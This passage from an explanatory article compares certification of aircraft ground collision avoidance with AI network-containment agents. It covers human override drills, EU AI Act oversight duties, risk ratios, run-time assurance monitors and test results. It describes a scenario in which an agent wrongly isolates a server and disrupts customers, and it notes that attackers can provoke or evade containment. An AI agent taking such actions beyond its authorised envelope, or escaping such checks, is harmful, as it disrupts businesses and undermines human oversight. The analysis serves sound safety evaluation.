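The choice of *τ* also needs care, because a company can improve its score just by allowing more time. When a person has to approve an action, the deadline depends on how fast the intruder moves. The FBI cites one firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached, and some were much faster. When a wrong action has to be reversed, the deadline depends on how long the business can do without the machine. An hour might be soon enough to reconnect a laptop but too long to wait for approval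 to isolate it.

Drills that record only response times also don't show whether the person decided correctly. If the chance of a timely response is 75% and one timely response in ten is wrong, the chance of a timely and correct override is about 68%.

### A file migration mistaken for ransomware

In the framework's other scenario, an agent mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware. It isolates the server, ends its users' sessions and freezes the account its software runs under, which takes down a service that customers use.

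An auditor would first check the agent's control state, which was reversible automated, and then whether the action was inside the envelope. It was not, because the company had declared the envelope without recording the migration. The logs were complete, a qualified person could intervene in time, and the rollback worked. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the company for not keeping its record of planned changes up to date. The auditor would also ask whether the supplier had tested the agent against changing conditions.

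*SecODD* gives freezing an important program's account as an example of a high-impact action, but in this scenario it treats the same freeze as merely reversible. Under the paper's own definitions, the company should have authorised the freeze beforehand. A company that adopts the framework could easily misclassify an action in the same way, since it has to assign every action to a state before it has seen in an emergency what the action affects.

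The scenario assumes that people respond quickly enough. With the 75% from the drills, the outcome would be less reassuring. Suppose a timely response takes the full 15 minutes and restoring the server takes another 10, while a server that gets no timely response stays isolated until the isolation lapses after four hours. The average outage is

0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 240 ≈ 79 minutes.

Raising the probability to 95% would cut this to about 36 minutes. Keeping the same staffing but letting the isolation lapse after one hour would cut it to about 34 minutes. A shorter expiry is cheaper than a night shift, but it reconnects an infected server after an hour if nobody has responded.

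The framework also turns the audit into a score for the responsibility of the company that uses the agent:

*L* = *α* · [action outside the envelope] + *β*(1 − *P*) + *γ* · [required safeguards missing].

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false. With all weights set to 1 and the required safeguards in place, the migration case scores 1 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.25. An action inside the envelope, taken when nobody could respond, scores 1. The comparison depends entirely on the weights, which each organisation or regulator would have to choose, so comparing scores from different companies is of little use. *SecODD* presents the score as a way to organise an investigation, not to calculate damages.

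Nobody has yet tested the framework in a working security team. Its passes and failures follow from the assumptions in the two scenarios, and its thresholds still need calibrating against real drills and incidents. Measuring *P* is useful even without the rest of the framework, because it replaces a general assurance of human oversight with a figure that somebody can check.

### What European law requires

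*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. According to The Art of Service's summary, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, they must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system.

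These duties do not apply yet. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components of critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety laws.

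Most containment software will probably be exempt from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory passage in the Act, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the European Commission's draft guidelines the same way in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

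It is less clear whether software that can cut off industrial equipment is exempt. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classifies AI that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders as not high-risk. But that system only alerts staff, and it is separate from the equipment that controls the grid. Software that isolates a grid operator's control computer differs in both respects. It may still be exempt, because the recital's exemption depends on what the software is for, even though a mistake could do as much physical damage as the failure of a safety component.

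Connected devices may be another exception. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports on a Commission document that classified AI cybersecurity components in wireless equipment as high-risk. The document predates the 2026 amendments, so it may no longer describe the law.

Even where Article 14 applies, it does not specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene. A containment system with a clearly marked stop button could appear to comply even if its operators reach the button in time in only half of the night drills. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight, and a measured probability of timely override would be better evidence than the presence of a button.

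## Testing whether the system prevents more harm than it causes

A timely override reduces the harm from wrong actions, but some harm remains, and regulators need to know whether the system still does more good than harm. Aviation engineers measure this with the risk ratio, which is the harm with the system divided by the harm without it. For ground collisions, LeClair and colleagues split the harm with the system into three parts:

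*R* = (*N* + *U* + *I*) / *B*.

*N* is the number of collisions that the system cannot prevent by design, *U* the number that it tries and fails to prevent, and *I* the number that it induces. *B* is the number that would have happened without the system. A ratio of 1 means that the system makes no overall difference, and a higher ratio means that it does more harm than good.

Suppose a fleet of light aircraft would have 100 ground collisions in ten million flight hours without the system. Ten of them happen during landing, when an inhibit keeps the system from acting. The system prevents 81 of the other 90, leaving 9. If it never causes a collision, the risk ratio is (10 + 9)/100, or 0.19. If it causes 85 collisions over the same period, the ratio is (10 + 9 + 85)/100, or 1.04, so the fleet would be slightly safer without the system even though it prevents 81% of the original collisions.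 Those 85 collisions amount to only one in about 118,000 flight hours, so test pilots would probably never see one.

### Failure limits for light aircraft

In July 2024 LeClair and colleagues published an FAA-sponsored roadmap for certifying automatic ground collision avoidance on single-engined piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds. They adapted the roadmap's failure limits from the FAA's 2017 guidance, *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)*.

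| Failure | Proposed limit, in flight hours |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation in cruise | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failure to prevent a collision | 1 in 1,000 |
| Activation that induces a collision risk, near airports | 1 in 10,000 |
| Activation that induces a collision risk, in cruise | 1 in 100,000 |

The nuisance limit applies to flights at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain. For continuous flight much closer to the mountains, the roadmap allows up to one nuisance activation in 10 hours.

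The limit of one failure to prevent a collision per 1,000 hours makes little sense as a crash rate. American general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft, had 0.98 fatal accidents from all causes per 100,000 flight hours in the 2019 fiscal year, about a hundredth of that limit. The figure is more plausible as a limit on how often the system is out of order. LeClair and colleagues also discuss a system that fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 activations, which would be a much more useful requirement.

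Induced harm gets the stricter limit because a wrong activation endangers someone who was safe. Auto GCAS puts doing no harm first for the same reason. The system also has far more opportunities to cause harm than to prevent it. If an aircraft would otherwise hit the ground once in 100,000 hours, a system that fails to prevent a tenth of these crashes leaves one crash per million hours. A system that flew a safe aircraft into the ground once in 10,000 hours would add 100 crashes per million hours.

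Even so, the roadmap's limit near airports is looser than usual. For light aircraft of this class, the FAA normally allows one "hazardous" failure per 100,000 hours. The roadmap sets the same limit for cruise, but its limit near airports is ten times looser. For the heaviest class of light aircraft, the FAA's normal limit is one per ten million hours.

LeClair and colleagues argue that the normal limits assume a flight that was safe before the failure, whereas a collision avoidance system mostly acts when a crash is already likely. This is a good reason to accept a system that sometimes fails to save people, but a weaker reason to accept induced harm, which by definition happens when there was no danger. The risk ratio is a better reason to accept some induced harm, because it shows whether the system prevents much more harm than it induces.

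Whether the proposed limits would keep the ratio below 1 depends heavily on pilots. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture*, cite an estimate that such systems could prevent up to 26.2% of fatal accidents in general aviation. That is about 0.26 per 100,000 hours. A system at the cruise limit would create a collision risk once in 100,000 hours, so to do more good than harm, no more than about a quarter of those activations could end in a fatal crash. Near airports, where the limit allows ten times as many, the share would have to be below about one in 40. (Accidents are not spread evenly over a flight, so these figures are rough.)

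In daylight and clear weather, LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to correct most wrong activations, even fairly close to the ground. In cloud, pilots would first have to check other instruments. Boeing had similar confidence in pilots with MCAS and was badly wrong. The roadmap reduces the danger by passing the system's commands through a separate autopilot that permits only normal manoeuvres and by giving pilots a disconnect switch. It also suggests suppressing activations aggressively near airports. That would make the looser limit there less worrying but leave pilots with less protection.

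### What 61 hours of flying can show

The roadmap draws on a test of an experimental system over 53 flights and 61.3 hours. The system avoided the ground in re-enactments of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations, but the testers found critical deficiencies in its software.

Suppose that a test of this length had produced no dangerous activation at all. If such activations occur at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

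*λ* = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*.

For a 61.3-hour test, this is about once in every 20 hours. A system that endangered the aircraft once in every 100 hours, a thousand times the cruise limit, would still have a 54% chance of completing the test without an incident.

Showing that dangerous activations occur less than once per 1,000 flight hours takes about 3,000 hours without one. Showing a rate below one per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A single dangerous activation in that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever engineers change the software, because the new version may have new faults.

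### Replaying real flights

Engineers can collect many more hours by running the software on real flights without letting it control the aircraft. Hook and colleagues fed a NASA-designed system the recorded positions of Cessna 172s flying around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles. In 3,377 flight hours, the system would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice an hour. It would have activated at least once on about 34% of the flights, none of which ended in a collision.

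This is far worse than the flight test suggested, but the software version was different and many of the aircraft were on training flights. Most activations came near runways, often as pilots practised landing and taking off again. The software suppresses activations inside a rectangle around each runway in its database, but aircraft often flew just outside it. In one month's data, this suppression reduced activations from 3,482 to 1,819. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of an airfield instead. That would prevent more nuisance activations but also remove protection from a larger area.

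Some activations were justified, for example when a pilot practised emergency landings away from any known runway. Others came from errors in the recorded altitude. The researchers also had to estimate each aircraft's bank angle from its path, and they did not account for wind.

A replay is also realistic only until the system first activates, because the activation would have changed the rest of the flight. Replays are useful for finding nuisance activations, but recordings of safe flights cannot show how many people the system would save.

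### What simulation adds, and what it assumes

Simulation lets engineers create thousands of dangerous situations without risking a pilot. To measure protection, Hook and colleagues generated 64,493 random scenarios in which a simulated Cessna flew towards the ground. The system activated in 49,804 of them and prevented a crash in 98.45% of those.

With so many activations, the sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points. But the result applies to one aircraft model, with a lone pilot and a fixed amount of fuel, over 2,500 square miles of southern California. Most of the failures happened over mountains, so a different mix of terrain would give a different rate. The researchers also reported a miss rate of zero after discarding the one scenario in which the system failed to activate before a crash. They discarded it because the aircraft had started too close to the ground.

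The system failed in 1.55% of activations, about 15 times the rate of 1 in 1,000 that the roadmap discusses. However, many of the failures happened close to stalling speed, when a light aircraft can barely climb. The simulation also revealed a fault that engineers can fix. The system prevented 96.61% of crashes with left turns, compared with 98.78% with right turns, probably because it predicted the path of left turns less accurately.

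These scenarios measured unresolved harm, because the aircraft was always heading for the ground. Finding induced harm requires simulating safe flights too. For TCAS, Lincoln Laboratory compared how each encounter unfolded with and without the system. It classed the danger as unresolved if the aircraft would have passed within 100 feet vertically either way, and as induced if they came that close only with TCAS.

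MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports a risk ratio of 1.59% for TCAS version 7.1, from 500,000 simulated encounters, when both crews follow their advisories. Real pilots are less reliable, and according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from a European air traffic research programme, this reduces the safety benefit of TCAS. If neither crew responded in a tenth of encounters, and TCAS made no difference in those, the ratio would be

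0.9 × 0.0159 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.11,

or about seven times as high. By comparison, the change from version 7.0 to 7.1 improved the ratio for obedient crews only from 1.61% to 1.59%. A more realistic model of the pilots may therefore matter more than another million encounters.

Engineers also have to simulate faults. According to LeClair and colleagues, nearly all the serious deficiencies first found in military ground collision avoidance involved inaccurate, corrupted or missing terrain data. A simulation cannot reveal such errors if it uses the software's own map to represent the real ground. Hook and colleagues used a separate, more detailed map for the ground and found that the system's map was typically about 15 feet too high. The designers had chosen a map compression method that errs high, which is safer but makes the system act slightly early.

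### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Some controllers are too complex to test thoroughly, especially if they use machine learning. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes a method called run-time assurance that partly avoids this problem. The complex controller flies the aircraft while a simpler safety monitor checks for imminent danger. If the monitor detects danger, a switch gives control to a recovery function until the danger has passed. Engineers then concentrate on verifying the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. Ground collision avoidance has the same structure, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

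Run-time assurance can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a learned autopilot flies towards danger once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or the recovery fails in one of every 1,000 such cases. If the failures are independent, a crash occurs once in a million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about three million flight hours without a crash, while demonstrating the two rates separately takes only about 3,000 flight hours in which the autopilot never flies towards danger and 3,000 successful simulated rescues.

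The autopilot and the monitor may not fail independently, because a wrong position from satellite navigation could mislead both. The monitor can also cause harm by taking over when there is no danger. A monitor that predicts several escape paths and checks each against a map is also fairly complex.

In network defence, an AI agent could choose the response while fixed rules reject any action that exceeds a cap or disables an emergency account. Engineers can test those rules thoroughly even if the agent is unpredictable. But while an aircraft usually has a safe recovery manoeuvre, such as a climb, a network often has no equivalent. If the rules stop the agent from isolating part of the network, the intruder may stay connected until a person responds.

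### Measuring the net effect of containment

The risk ratio also works for containment if money or lost working time replaces the count of collisions. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, which reports an experiment at KTH, includes runs with no defence, so a ratio can be calculated from its results. The table covers runs with simulated employees at work, and its two cost columns are for the exploring attacker.

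| Defender | Cost of the attack | Cost of the defence | Risk ratio, exploring attacker | Risk ratio, direct attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hand-written policy | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1.12 | 3.30 |
| Better learned agent | 3,032 | 5,565 | 0.79 | 2.02 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 0.26 | 1.03 |

The hand-written policy prevented 81% of the damage from the exploring attacker, but its ratio is still above 1. The losses counted against the defence include those from justified shutdowns, so not all of them are induced harm. On these figures, the better of the learned agents would break even only if about 56% of attacks came from exploring attackers.

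All of these runs included an attack, but most companies are not under attack most of the time. When there is no attack, there is no attack damage to prevent, so any disruption the defender causes is harm with no benefit. A fair test of containment has to include many days without an attack.

The runs without a defence also exposed a mistake. For a while the attack software was barely working, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the fault only when the undefended systems also did very well. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack to check that it still succeeded.

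### Trials before and after the software gets authority

A company can first run containment software on its live network without letting it act, as Microsoft does with new detectors. The software records what it would have isolated, and analysts check whether each decision was right. With 300 servers, ten days without a wrong decision gives 3,000 server-days. By the same formula as for flight hours, that suggests fewer than one wrongful isolation per 1,000 server-days.

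This estimate is less reliable than it seems because the servers are not independent. A software update the day after a ten-day trial ends could set off the same false alarm on all 300. The trial should therefore last long enough to include updates, migrations and end-of-month work, even if ten days would provide the required number of server-days.

Replaying the logs of past attacks can show whether the software would have acted before the damage was done. But the company can replay only attacks that somebody discovered, and the logs can't show what an intruder would have done after the software cut them off. The intruder might have given up or switched to another account.

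Neither method reveals the side effects of real actions. In an early version of the KTH experiment, isolating a computer also stopped it from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer detect what was happening on it. Some commands failed because a queue was full, but the defender continued as if they had worked. The simulated employees sometimes switched computers back on after the defender shut them down. A company can look for such problems on a practice network, then let the software act on a few unimportant computers.

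A company needs 59 successful override drills in a row to show with 95% confidence that staff respond in time at least 95% of the time. Staff who respond in time only 90% of the time would still have about a 35% chance of succeeding in ten drills in a row.

The company should also measure the harm to its business, because software with high precision can still cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose the software correctly isolates 99 laptops, preventing 50 units of harm each time, and wrongly isolates one central server, causing 6,000 units of harm, including the whole recovery. Its precision is 99%, but it has prevented 4,950 units of harm and caused 6,000.

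### Attackers adapt, and terrain does not

In aviation, a rare fault stays rare unless the aircraft or the way people fly it changes. If a ground collision system fails in one of every million situations, pilots will encounter that failure about that often, because terrain does not deliberately exploit faults in the software. An intruder who finds an equally rare fault in containment software can trigger it on purpose every time. Random testing would almost never find such a fault, and the average failure rate would not reveal it.

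Companies therefore need to give testers time to study how the software works and then attack it. The testers should try both to avoid detection and to provoke wrongful isolations, since an attacker may want either. The worst failure they cause is more informative than the average result, because a real attacker will repeat whatever works.

Test results for containment also go out of date faster. A ground collision system that passes its tests should perform about as well next year if nobody changes the aircraft, the software or the map. Containment software can get worse without any change, as intruders learn which actions it ignores and which ones make it lock out the company's own staff. The company therefore has to repeat the test attacks regularly.
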